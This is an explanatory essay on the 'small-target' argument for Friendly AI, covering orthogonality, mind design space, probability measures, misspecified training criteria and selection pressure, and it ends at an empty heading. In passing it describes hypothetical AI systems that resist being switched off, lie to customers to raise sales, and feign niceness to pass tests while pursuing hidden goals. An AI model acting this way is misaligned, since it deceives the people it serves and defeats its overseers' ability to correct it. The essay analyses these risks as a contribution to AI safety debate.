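# Random draw or directed search: two readings of the small-target argument for Friendly AI

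## What the small-target argument says and where it is ambiguous

The premise of the small-target argument is that, of all the goals a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could have, only a tiny part would lead to a future that humans could endorse. The conclusion is that an AI will not have such goals unless someone deliberately aims for them. People who regard advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction often give this as a reason for working on an AI's goals before anyone builds it.

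The argument goes back mainly to three writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written about the goals of AI since 2001. His best-known early treatment is the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), and his latest is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with Nate Soares. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out the relation between an AI's intelligence and its goals in a 2012 paper. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency.

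### Final goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Money is rarely a final goal, since most people want it for what it buys. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives deliberately odd examples for artificial agents: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely, or maximizing the number of paperclips in the future. He adds that an AI with simple goals like these would be easier to create than one with a human-like set of values.

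Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, so an agent clever enough to be dangerous could want only paperclips. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which an agent can use for any end. The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The small-target argument needs something like this thesis, because if high intelligence by itself guaranteed that an agent had good goals, it would hardly matter how many other goals one could list.

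### Mind design space

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky maps mind design space, the set of all possible mind designs. All humans fit into a tiny dot on this map. Around the dot is a region of minds that are smarter than humans but still recognizably people, and around that is a wider region of whatever such people might grow into. All other possible minds lie beyond it. Mind design space is itself part of a larger space of optimization processes, Yudkowsky's term for systems that hit small targets in large search spaces. Natural selection is one, since it produces working wings and eyes, but it is not a mind.

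Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the 2008 chapter, gives a genetic reason why humans take up so little of the space of possible minds. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and each gene is present, independently, in half the population. Then only 1 organism in 1,024 has the full working set, and a partial set brings no reliable advantage. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species, and people differ only in the details. Bostrom makes the same point with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us but whose brains are nearly identical.

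The numbers attached to the map are assumptions chosen for illustration. Yudkowsky considers minds that one could specify in a trillion bits or less, which gives 2 to the power of a trillion possibilities. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a short page on the same idea, supposes a billion binary design choices and gets 2 to the power of a billion. With either figure, a claim that every possible mind does something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that what "AIs" will want is a bad question, since the word covers nearly the whole map.

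### Friendly AI and acceptable goals

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term, as Goertzel notes in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, and meant by it actions that benefit humans and do not harm them. He explicitly did not mean copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) defined the term by motivations instead of conduct: a Friendly AI has benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. The term covers both an AI built to have specified, beneficial motivations and the knowledge needed to build one.

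Acceptable goals are a broader category, covering any goals under which a very powerful AI would leave a future that humans could endorse, even if the AI acquired them by luck. The category's boundary is also unclear. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that if you ask twenty futurists what perfectly Friendly behaviour would be, you get twenty answers. So the "target" in the small-target argument is a region containing many different goals, and the claim is that even this region is small.

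There are two separate reasons to think so. One, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, is that human values are extremely complicated and introspection does not reveal this at a glance, so a simple formula that sounds right will probably leave out something important.

The other ground is that even goals that have nothing to do with humans can be dangerous in a very powerful agent. If such goals were harmless, and therefore acceptable, the target would be large. Omohundro (2008) opens the published version of his paper with a chess-playing robot and argues that even this machine will be dangerous unless its makers design it very carefully. Bostrom later named this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. A robot whose only goal is to play chess plays better with more computing hardware,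 and it can't play if someone switches it off. Humans need scarce resources to live, so a sufficiently powerful agent could destroy them without malice, by putting resources such as energy to another use. The words "very powerful" in the definition matter because the same goal in an ordinary chess program threatens nobody.

### The premises and the missing step

With these terms the argument is short:

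1. A powerful AI could have any of a very large number of final goals.
2. Acceptable goals are a tiny part of them.
3. Therefore a powerful AI will not have acceptable goals unless someone aims for them.

The orthogonality thesis and the width of mind design space support the first line, and the complexity of human values and instrumental convergence support the second. But these two lines describe only what an AI could be like, so they don't by themselves establish the conclusion, which is about what people will actually get when they build one. That also depends on the build process, meaning whatever produces the AI and its goals, such as programming, evolution or training.

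Table salt shows that an outcome can be rare among the possibilities and still be likely. The sodium and chloride ions in a dish of brine could settle into an astronomical number of arrangements, and only a tiny fraction of these are regular cubic lattices. Yet brine reliably dries into cubic crystals without anyone aiming for them, because the physical process strongly favours that arrangement.

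To rule out something similar for AI, the argument needs a bridge premise:

- **Bridge premise.** Unless someone aims the build process at acceptable goals, it does not favour them strongly enough to make up for their small share of the possibilities.

With the bridge premise, the conclusion follows, at least as a claim about what is likely. Short versions of the argument tend to omit this premise. Yudkowsky and colleagues, for instance, describe the challenge of Friendly AI as "reaching into the enormous design space of possible minds" to select one that itself prefers Friendliness. This describes deliberate selection but doesn't explain how an AI would get its goals if nobody selected for Friendliness, so readers have to imagine that process themselves.

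One critic, Gyges, treats reasoning of this sort in *Counting Arguments and AI* as a counting argument, which holds that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities are of that kind. Gyges takes the pattern from creationist writing about biology. The creationist counts the possible states of, say, the amino acids in a protein, argues that a vanishingly small fraction of them function at all, and concludes that it is basically impossible to find those at random. The words "at random" act as a bridge premise by specifying how the outcome comes about, but a different account of that process could serve as the premise instead.

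### Possibility, probability and difficulty

People often shorten the argument to a slogan such as "most possible minds are unfriendly". Taken literally, this is only a statement about proportion, but people use it to make at least three different claims.

The possibility claim is that highly intelligent, unfriendly minds could exist. A single coherent example would establish it, and mind design space is so large that it is easy to believe there is one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim of this type, as the words "in principle" indicate. It contradicts the view that a superintelligent AI would have to be benevolent, but it does not address how often anyone would build a malevolent or indifferent one.

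The probability claim is that we will get an unfriendly mind. Goertzel reports that Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, saw almost no chance that a dramatically superhuman mind would worry about human benefit. De Garis drew a parallel with the way humans exploit less intelligent creatures, so a probability claim need not rest on counting minds. If it does, it needs the bridge premise.

The difficulty claim is that someone must specify a great deal to get an acceptable mind. If acceptable goals make up a fraction *f* of the possible goals, singling them out takes about log₂(1/*f*) bits of information, or that many yes-or-no decisions. For a fraction of one in a million, that is about 20. The fraction has meaning only given a reference measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possible goals. If human values are as complicated as Yudkowsky thinks, specifying them would take vastly more than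 20 decisions, unless the AI can learn most of them by studying people.

A difficult task can still be likely to succeed. A safe with a six-digit combination has a million possible settings, so a thief who guesses once will almost certainly fail. The owner opens it every morning because she has the 20 bits of information needed to pick out the right setting. Yudkowsky makes a related point about engineering. Nobody can predict in general whether an arbitrary computational system will carry out multiplication, but engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that bears 30-ton vehicles, without being able to say which arbitrary structures would. A person can therefore agree that acceptable goals are extremely hard to specify and still think, without contradiction, that a competent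 project would probably succeed.

Bostrom says in a footnote that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible under his thesis, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, including one that respects humans.

### Two readings

Most of the disagreement about the argument concerns the probability claim, and there the bridge premise admits two quite different readings.

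On the random-sampling reading, an AI's goals are like a draw from a distribution that does not favour acceptable goals. The AI ends up with unacceptable goals because nearly all possible goals are unacceptable.

On the optimization-process reading, a directed search selects an AI's goals by a criterion that differs from human values. The AI ends up with unacceptable goals because those are the goals that best fit the criterion.

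Suppose a woman goes to a large library for one particular cookbook. If she shuts her eyes and pulls a book from the shelves, she will almost certainly get the wrong one, because nearly all the books are wrong ones. If she types the wrong title into the catalogue and follows the shelf mark, she will also get the wrong book, even though the search worked perfectly. Predicting the first failure requires knowing what is on the shelves, but predicting the second requires knowing what she typed, because she would miss the cookbook even if the library owned a thousand copies. Ten blind draws will also probably produce ten unrelated books, while ten searches for the same wrong title will produce the same book each time.

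An early example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) shows what the catalogue error might look like in an AI. He imagines that an AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a goal that it could satisfy by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This outcome is terrible but hardly arbitrary, because the faces are obviously related to what the trainers asked for, much as the wrong book has an exact relation to the title on the screen.

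The condition "unless someone aims for them" also means something different in each reading. If goals come from something like a blind draw, aiming for acceptable goals means choosing them instead of leaving them to chance. If goals come from a search, a criterion already steers the result, so aiming means finding a better criterion and making sure the search follows it.

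## Unfriendly goals as random draws from the possible minds

To state the random-sampling reading exactly, take the set G of all final goals a powerful AI could have, and inside it the set A of acceptable ones. A reference measure μ gives every set of goals a size between 0 and 1, and gives the whole of G the size 1. "Acceptable goals are a tiny part of the possible goals" then means that μ(A) is a very small number. The reading adds the assumption that the build process draws in proportion to the measure. For any set of goals S,

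P(the AI's goal is in S) = μ(S).

Substituting A for S gives the conclusion. If acceptable goals have a measure of one in a billion, the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting them. The bridge premise requires something weaker than strict proportion between probability and measure.

G contains only the goals of AI systems that work. Gyges points out that most things made at random would not be minds, and compares a literal random draw to a very large untrained neural network, which yields nothing or white noise. So the whole AI can't be a random draw. Highly capable systems are a tiny part of what the builders could have made. The assumption has to be that the builders succeed in making one, and that their success doesn't affect which goal it ends up with.

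Someone might accept the assumption because the process really is random with respect to goals, as shuffling is with respect to card order, or because they have no idea what the process does. A person who has never opened a new pack of cards could reasonably give the ace of spades a 1 in 52 chance of being on top. But the factory packs its cards in a fixed order, so after opening one pack, the person would know the top card of the next and would drop the estimate, which reflected only their ignorance. If the pack were well shuffled, the same estimate would describe the shuffling, and seeing earlier packs would not change it. AI developers do not shuffle goals in any obvious sense, so the random-sampling reading has to rest mostly on ignorance.

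### Indifference and Bertrand's chord

The usual rule for turning ignorance into probabilities is the principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. It gives possibilities equal probability when nothing we know favours one of them. The rule works well for coins, dice and cards, where everyone agrees on what the possibilities are, but it can give conflicting probabilities when there are several natural ways to list them.

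The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the standard example in 1889. Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Now draw a chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand found three answers:

- **Endpoints.** Choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first end. The chord is longer than a side only if the other end falls on the arc between the two remaining corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
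- **Radius.** Choose a radius at random, choose a point along it at random, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side only if the point is on the half nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
- **Midpoint.** Choose a point at random inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side only if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

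Each method seems to treat all chords alike, but the methods spread different quantities evenly. Let d be the chord's distance from the centre, as a fraction of the radius. The radius method spreads d evenly between 0 and 1, while the midpoint method spreads d² evenly. A person who knows nothing about d also knows nothing about d², but no distribution is even over both.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference. In this problem, the principle requires only that the probabilities stay the same when the circle is rotated. Rotation changes a chord's direction but not its length, so once the directions are evenly spread, the lengths can follow any distribution.

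Philosophers and physicists have tried to rescue the principle. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed extending indifference to everything the problem leaves unstated. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer should not depend on either, and only 1/2 meets that condition. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that this solution, too, depends on how someone selects the chords. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi defend the principle in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), provided that the question is unambiguous and one applies indifference where the randomization truly occurs. The dispute continues. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel published a book about it in 2024, and *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) replies to him.

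Whether the 2014 defence or the 2015 criticism is right matters little for the small-target argument, because both draw attention to how the chord is produced. The bridge premise must likewise specify how goals are produced.

### A target with ten features

Suppose a goal is acceptable only if it has ten particular features, such as giving weight to people's freedom or to variety in their lives. Any goal either has or lacks each feature, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and only the one with all ten is acceptable. Here too, the chance of getting it depends on which cases one treats as equally likely.

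| Equally likely cases | Number of cases | Chance of an acceptable goal | Weight of the acceptable combination, compared with one that has five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | the same |
| Every number of features, from 0 to 10 | 11 | 1 in 11 | 252 times as much |
| "Acceptable" and "not acceptable" | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1,023 times as much |

The last column shows what each choice costs in evenness. There are 252 combinations with exactly five features, for example, and if every number of features is equally likely, those 252 have to share the same 1 in 11 that the perfect combination has to itself. (For the bottom row, the unacceptable combinations share their half equally.)

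The 1-in-2 answer fails because the same reasoning gives an AI an even chance of wanting only paperclips, an even chance of wanting only staples and an even chance of wanting only digits of pi. These probabilities add up to one and a half, but the outcomes exclude one another, so the total cannot be more than one.

The 1-in-11 answer is harder to dismiss. Suppose a single success rate p governs all ten features and, since nobody knows its value, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of getting all ten is then the average of p¹⁰ over that range, which is 1/11. The shared rate might reflect how well the builders' method transfers what they care about into the machine, so that most features come through if the method is good and fail if it is bad. Giving every combination equal weight instead treats the features as ten separate coin flips, so nine successes would not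 make a tenth more likely.

With a hundred features instead of ten, the coin-flip answer drops to about 1 in 10³⁰, while the shared-rate answer drops only to 1 in 101. Both calculations use the same number of goals and the same small number of acceptable ones. They differ in whether they assume the features of a good goal occur separately or together, which counting goals cannot determine.

### Weighting by description length

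Real goals do not come as lists of ten features, and there may be infinitely many of them. If so, they can't all be equally probable, because their probabilities would add up to infinity if each were positive and to zero if each were zero, rather than to one. One can make the list finite, as Yudkowsky does by cutting it off at a trillion bits, or give some goals less weight than others.

One well-known way to weight goals uses description length. If K is the number of bits in the shortest computer program for a goal, written in some fixed language, the goal gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves the weight. Gyges describes the rule's original use, which was to weight hypotheses rather than goals. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfect reasoner, starts from the Solomonoff prior, which gives a hypothesis that takes an n-bit program a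 prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

Counting programs gives some justification for the rule. If a machine reads a goal from the first K bits of a program of some large length N and ignores the rest, then 2ᴺ⁻ᴷ of the 2ᴺ programs of that length contain the goal, a share of 2⁻ᴷ. Giving all programs equal probability therefore gives goals very unequal probabilities, just as giving all midpoints equal probability makes some distances from the centre more likely than others.

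Under this weighting, complicated goals are very improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that "make as many paperclips as possible" takes 100 bits to describe and the simplest acceptable goal takes 1,000. The paperclip goal is then 2⁹⁰⁰ (about 10²⁷¹) times as probable. If human values are as complicated as Yudkowsky thinks, and an acceptable goal has to spell them out, a draw weighted by description length has almost no chance of producing an acceptable goal.

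But the length of a description depends on the language. Switching to another language changes K by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two, and this amount may easily exceed 900 bits. A description also gets shorter when it can refer to something the reader already knows. "The flat where Anna lives" works as an address only for someone who knows where she lives. Similarly, a machine that already contains a detailed model of people might need only a few more bits to represent "what these people would want if they thought it over", even though a full list of what they would want is enormous. That phrase may still not pick out an acceptable goal.

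Gyges takes encouragement from the Solomonoff prior, which gives simple problems more weight. The No Free Lunch theorems state that any two optimization algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, which seems to imply that optimization could never work. As Gyges notes, Hutter and his collaborators proved that the theorems fail under the Solomonoff weighting, because nearly all of the probability then lies in a small, simple part of the space. Gyges concludes that the size of the whole space is no cause for alarm, because nobody needs to search all of it. This is a fair objection to counting every mind equally, but it does not show that acceptable goals are any more likely, because the simple part might be full of paperclip maximizers.

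The word "simple" is also ambiguous. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, and in the discussion below it she called the preference of neural networks for simple functions "good news for alignment". One commenter strongly disagreed, saying that essentially all hope about the biases of neural networks came from their not being like an actual simplicity prior. Belrose replied that she did not mean the Solomonoff prior, which favors short programs. By a simple function she meant something like a low-frequency one, whose output varies slowly as its input changes. The two were using different measures, since a goal could be simple in Belrose's sense and still need a very long program, or have a short program and not be simple in her sense.

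### Whether any measure on minds is the right one

In another forum comment, Belrose asked people to stop calling mind-space "enormously broad" and added, "How have you established a measure on mind-space that isn't totally arbitrary?" The ten-feature case supports her objection, because nobody has shown whether combinations of features, programs, or numbers of features should be treated as equally likely. The circle in Bertrand's problem has a symmetry that everyone recognises, but that symmetry does not settle the answer, and possible minds have no symmetry nearly as obvious.

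Counting goals rather than minds is also a choice. Each goal covers all the minds that have it, and one goal may cover vastly more minds than another. Someone who counted the possible settings of a neural network would therefore get different proportions from someone who counted goals, even if both agreed on which networks had which goals.

This objection undermines any confidence, optimistic or pessimistic, that rests only on the size of the space of possible minds. It doesn't support optimism, because if no probability measure is privileged, neither is one that assigns acceptable goals a probability of one half. People also can't avoid the issue by declining to name a probability, since they have to decide whether to build the machine, and any decision makes sense only for some range of odds.

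### Small under almost any measure

A defender can accept that there is no privileged measure and reply that this makes no difference, because almost every way of spreading probability over possible minds gives acceptable goals a tiny share unless someone has built human values into it. In the ten-feature case, the 1-in-2 answer came from singling out acceptability. The shared success rate also depended on human values, since success was defined as getting the features that humans want. If success had meant getting an arbitrary mixture of wanted and unwanted features, a high rate would not have made acceptable goals more likely.

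Critics can object that "almost all measures" is itself a count of measures, and so needs a measure of its own. They are right, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the defender has a version of the reply that holds for every measure. Suppose there are a million species, each with its own set of acceptable goals, and no goal is acceptable to more than one species. Under any measure, the sets' shares of all possible goals can't add up to more than 1, so fewer than a thousand species can have a share larger than one in a thousand. Humans can be among them only by luck or because something connects the measure with humans.

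This version still relies on two assumptions. The first is that acceptable goals do not overlap between species. That is false of a goal such as leaving everyone alone, though instrumental convergence suggests that few goals of a very powerful agent would be so harmless. The second is that, without any such connection, humans are no more likely than other species to be lucky. This still applies the principle of indifference, but far more modestly than giving equal probability to every possible goal. On balance, the reply seems sound as a claim about the target's size.

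However, the random-sampling reading also requires the build process to draw from one of the measures on which the share of acceptable goals is small, and the reply does not show that it does. The reply shows that any process that regularly produces acceptable goals must contain information about humans, but not how much of that information real build processes contain.

Only a vanishingly small fraction of all strings of a thousand letters and spaces make sense in English, on any measure not designed around English. Yet pupils at an English school write entire essays in English, because the process that produces the essays contains a lot of information about the language. Someone who reasoned from the rarity of English strings would be right that this information had to come from somewhere, but badly wrong to predict that the next essay would be gibberish.

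AI systems also have a source of such information, since humans build them and wrote much of their training text. Belrose asks whether systems trained on similar data might arrive at similar concepts and values, much as separate species evolve similar traits. If so, the build process would be nothing like a draw that ignores the target. A defender could reasonably start from the tiny share and revise it using what is known about the process, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on the revision. With the school essay, one would start from odds of many billions to one against English and abandon them on learning where the writer goes to school.

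A build process can also depend heavily on what humans want and still miss the target almost every time. Suppose that it gets each feature of an acceptable goal right 90% of the time, independently of the others. With ten features, it succeeds about 35% of the time, which is about 357 times as often as coin flips would. With a hundred features, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Raising the reliability to 99% per feature brings the chance back up to about 37%. Even at 90% reliability, the failures would differ from those of a blind draw, because the typical AI would have about ninety of the hundred features, compared with about fifty from coin flips.

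## Unfriendly goals as the output of a search aimed at something else

Unlike a blind draw, a search uses a criterion to keep some candidates and discard others. On the optimization-process reading, the candidates are possible AI designs, each with a final goal. The criterion gives every design a score, and the search stops at a design that scores well enough. Call the set of all such designs T. The AI will be acceptable if the search happens to stop at a design in T whose goal is in A, the set of acceptable goals.

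The size of A does not appear in this definition, just as the number of cookbooks in the library made no difference to the woman who typed the wrong title. The danger comes from the mismatch between the search criterion and acceptable goals.

Tim Tyler pointed out in a comment on *A primer on risks from AI* that salt crystals, New York and Linux all exist even though they are rare among the possibilities. But programmers got Linux by testing code and keeping what made a better operating system, and the same tests would not have given them a good novel.

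### The searcher and the search that built it

Yudkowsky uses "optimization process" for two kinds of search. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* explains that the large search space can consist of possible futures, as in planning, or of possible designs, as in invention. A powerful AI searches among futures for ones that satisfy its own final goal, while the process that builds it searches among designs, guided by whatever leads the builders to keep one and drop another. Natural selection built the cat's brain by favoring designs that left more descendants, but when the cat learns to hunt, its brain does its own search for ways to catch the mouse.

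A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at hitting its own small targets, but that skill is no evidence that its builders hit theirs. People can miss this when they confuse the AI's search with the builders' search.

They can also wrongly assume that an AI must want whatever its builders selected it for. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a 2026 essay, distinguishes an agent's revealed goal from its internal goals. An outside observer can infer a revealed goal from the fact that a thing persists or spreads, so even a growing ice crystal has one. Internal goals are those the agent represents in its own model of the world. An animal's revealed goal is to spread its genes, but the essay holds that this is never its internal goal. Selection instead gave animals drives such as hunger and lust, which used to lead to offspring often enough. Likewise, an AI that developers select for earning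 high reward need not want reward.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky measures the power of an optimization process by how improbable an equally good result would be if someone picked at random. The random pick is only a baseline, as sea level is for the height of mountains. He adds in the other essay that "improbably" good designs become probable once an optimization process is around. So his talk of tiny targets in huge spaces doesn't show that he thinks of an AI's goals as a random draw.

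An AI that redesigns itself builds its own successor and uses its current final goal as the criterion for choosing the design. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he expects that taking it would lead to murders. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become benevolent because its benevolent successor would make fewer paperclips. If this is right, self-improvement makes the AI more capable but preserves any mistake the first search made in its goal.

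### Four ways to miss

The most obvious way for a search to miss friendly goals is to use the wrong criterion. Suppose a firm tests thousands of sales programs and keeps the one that sells most. If customers buy more from a program that lies to them, the firm will keep a program that pursues sales by any means. A less thorough search might have stopped at an honest program with decent sales, so a more thorough search can make the outcome worse.

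Even if a criterion gives the right verdict in every case the builders test, many goals can satisfy it and still differ in untested cases. A dog gets a treat each morning for bringing in the newspaper, which always lies on the doormat. The dog may have learned to fetch newspapers or to fetch whatever lies on the doormat, and the owner can't tell which until a parcel arrives. Suppose an AI can meet thirty kinds of situation, each with one right and one wrong response, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, patterns of response. Builders who test twenty kinds, and accept only an AI that gets all twenty right, rule out all but about a millionth of the patterns. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, only one of which is right in all ten untested kinds.

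Some goals are also easier than others to build or learn, so a search may reach them first even if its criterion doesn't favour them. Bostrom, for example, argues that simple goals are easier to build than human-like ones. Arbital's more technical example is AIXI-tl, a version of Hutter's AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. AIXI-tl's goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework it to have the goal of creating massive diamonds. A team that built on this architecture would get an AI with goals about its own inputs, whatever goals the team had preferred.

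Finally, the builders may select for ability and leave the goals unconstrained. A chess club that picks its team by results gets strong players, but the results don't show whether they play for love of the game, for prize money or to please a parent. Arbital argues that a paperclip maximizer would do science, or pretend to be nice, as long as this led to more paperclips. It would therefore perform as well from day to day as an agent with other goals, so a performance test would not weed it out. Yudkowsky imagines researchers building an AI this way. They pile up working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, select for what works and merely expect the result to be friendly.

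### What settles the remainder

A wrong criterion causes harm systematically rather than by chance. If the firm repeats its search, it will get another liar. A bias towards easy goals is just as systematic, since every team that builds on AIXI-tl faces the same restriction.

A search that tests too few cases, or selects only for ability, instead leaves acceptable and unacceptable designs tied, with both kinds in T. Something other than the criterion must then break the tie, such as the starting point of the search, the order in which it tries designs, an accident along the way, or a bias towards easy goals. If accidents break the tie, the AI's goal is a random draw, though from T and not from all possible minds. The two readings therefore overlap, because a directed search can narrow a billion patterns of response to 1,024 and leave the choice among those to chance.

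The chance of an acceptable goal then depends on how the search chooses among the tied patterns. If all 1,024 are equally likely, the builders have 1 chance in 1,024 of getting the one they want. But if the search tends to find designs that apply one principle everywhere, the chance could be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on whether the right principle or a wrong one is the easiest that fits the twenty tests.

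These odds still require a reference measure, but a much less arbitrary one than a measure over all possible minds. A design's weight is how often this particular search would end there over many runs. For a small search, people can find these frequencies by running it repeatedly. Nobody can yet do that for a search that produces a superintelligent AI, so any figure for that case is an extrapolation.

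### Natural selection as a test case

Natural selection, which made eyes, wings and brains, shows that a search can be powerful and directed without being friendly. Gyges explains that mutation is random and adds noise, but evolution isn't random, because every time a mutation spreads or fails to spread, some noise disappears and the genes carry more information. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Optimization* to listeners who think his talk of tiny targets sounds like creationism.

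This search selects for reproduction, which has no fixed connection with anyone's welfare. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their hosts from the inside. Natural selection can even drive a species to extinction, as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* notes. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich call natural selection ruthlessly competitive and point out that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. They think intelligent aliens, having also evolved, would plausibly share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power.

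The other misses also occurred in evolution. Sexual desire led reliably to children until people invented contraception, which did not exist while selection was shaping the desire. Selection also favored goals that were easier to build. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* observes that a worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat but cannot have the goal of getting a job, because it has no concept of a job. For the same reason, no animal could have had the goal of spreading its genes until it had a concept of genes. Selection for general intelligence also seems to have left open much of what people would do with it, and they now use it for pursuits as varied as pure mathematics and monastic life.

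The criterion determines only some features of the result, and other factors determine the rest. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, and both have wings because flight favours them. But birds fly on feathers and bats on stretched skin. Flight does not determine that difference, and the different bodies the two groups started with must have influenced it greatly.

Natural selection has limits as a forecast for AI. It has produced only one species capable of building a civilization, and nobody directed it, whereas developers can look at what their search has produced, change the criterion and start again. Human beings are also an awkward example of an unfriendly result. Natural selection's criterion was not kindness, yet it produced creatures who worry about animal welfare, and some who worry about strangers who died centuries ago. So a search whose criterion differs from human values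 can still produce a goal with some good in it. Natural selection does show that a search's power is no reason to expect it to produce good goals.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asks whether we can trust evolution to take our species in desirable directions. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy to change the fitness function of future intelligent life, which in the terms used here means changing the criterion.

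### Selection among competing agents

In the discussion so far, the search ends once the AI exists. But if many AI systems compete, copy themselves and modify themselves, selection continues and may weed out some goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted in 2010 that AI systems developed under evolutionary pressure would be selected for reproductive fitness. Some critics think such pressure refutes the orthogonality thesis.

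Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that an AI without the overhead of making useless paperclips would become better at existing than its rivals and eventually displace them. He compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stand for quite a while, but it will not right itself once it falls.

The fullest recent version is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer called lumpenspace. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition would not leave such a goal in place. To keep it, the AI would have to preserve the concept of a paperclip while its whole understanding of physics changed, reject any change to itself that would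 make its motives more adaptive, and hold off rivals that pursue intelligence and power directly. Because all this takes resources, lumpenspace expects the winners to be agents that value intelligence itself, and cites human history as weak evidence. Simple drives seem to broaden in clever animals, as when the human urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the cosmic microwave background.

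Defenders usually reply that orthogonality concerns which designs can be built, not which will arise. Arbital's version of the thesis is explicitly not meant to hold for every way of constructing agents, so someone who accepts it can agree that competition makes some goals far more common than others.

This reply addresses Berglas's argument about displacement, but only part of lumpenspace's essay. Arbital also states a strong form of the thesis, on which an agent with a given goal need not be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. It concedes that it would count against this claim if agents had special difficulty ensuring that they kept pursuing goals other than benevolence. An agent might have such difficulty holding on to "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changes. Whether it would is an open question about how minds work, and the distinction between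 possible and likely designs doesn't answer it.

Even if an odd goal does slow an AI system's growth, how much that matters depends on how long the competition lasts. If two systems start out equal, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9.9% because it uses a few resources on its odd goal, the first is only about 10% larger after a century. It is about two and a half times as large after a thousand years, and nearly 9,000 times as large after ten thousand. A paperclip maximizer could also avoid most of this disadvantage by waiting until it had no rivals before making paperclips. Lumpenspace grants that an agent with a stupid goal might win early and lock in its position, calls this the real crux, and answers that keeping control forever would itself require more and more intelligence. That seems true, but an agent can keep getting smarter in order to make paperclips.

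Competition may not favour intelligence. One reader of the essay noted that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might beat a few brilliant ones.

Defenders who reply that orthogonality is only a claim about possible designs can no longer use it as the bridge premise, and must support that premise with facts about the build process. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the modest thesis about what is possible and then reason as if intelligence and motives were almost unrelated in practice, which makes hostile AI look more likely than the argument warrants.

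The selection-pressure objection supplies some of those facts. Competition is a directed search whose criterion is survival and growth, so if the objection succeeds, the resulting goals will suit survival and growth. That counts against the random-sampling reading, and perhaps against paperclip-making as a likely goal, but it gives no reason to expect acceptable goals. Lumpenspace says this too, and does not think peaceful coexistence is likely. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* is more hopeful, because selection narrows the range of plausible agents and a good theory of selection might help people predict which agents a given training process will produce. But such a theory would make people safer only if they used it to change the process, or if the narrower range already consisted mostly of agents they could live with.

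## What Yudkowsky wrote

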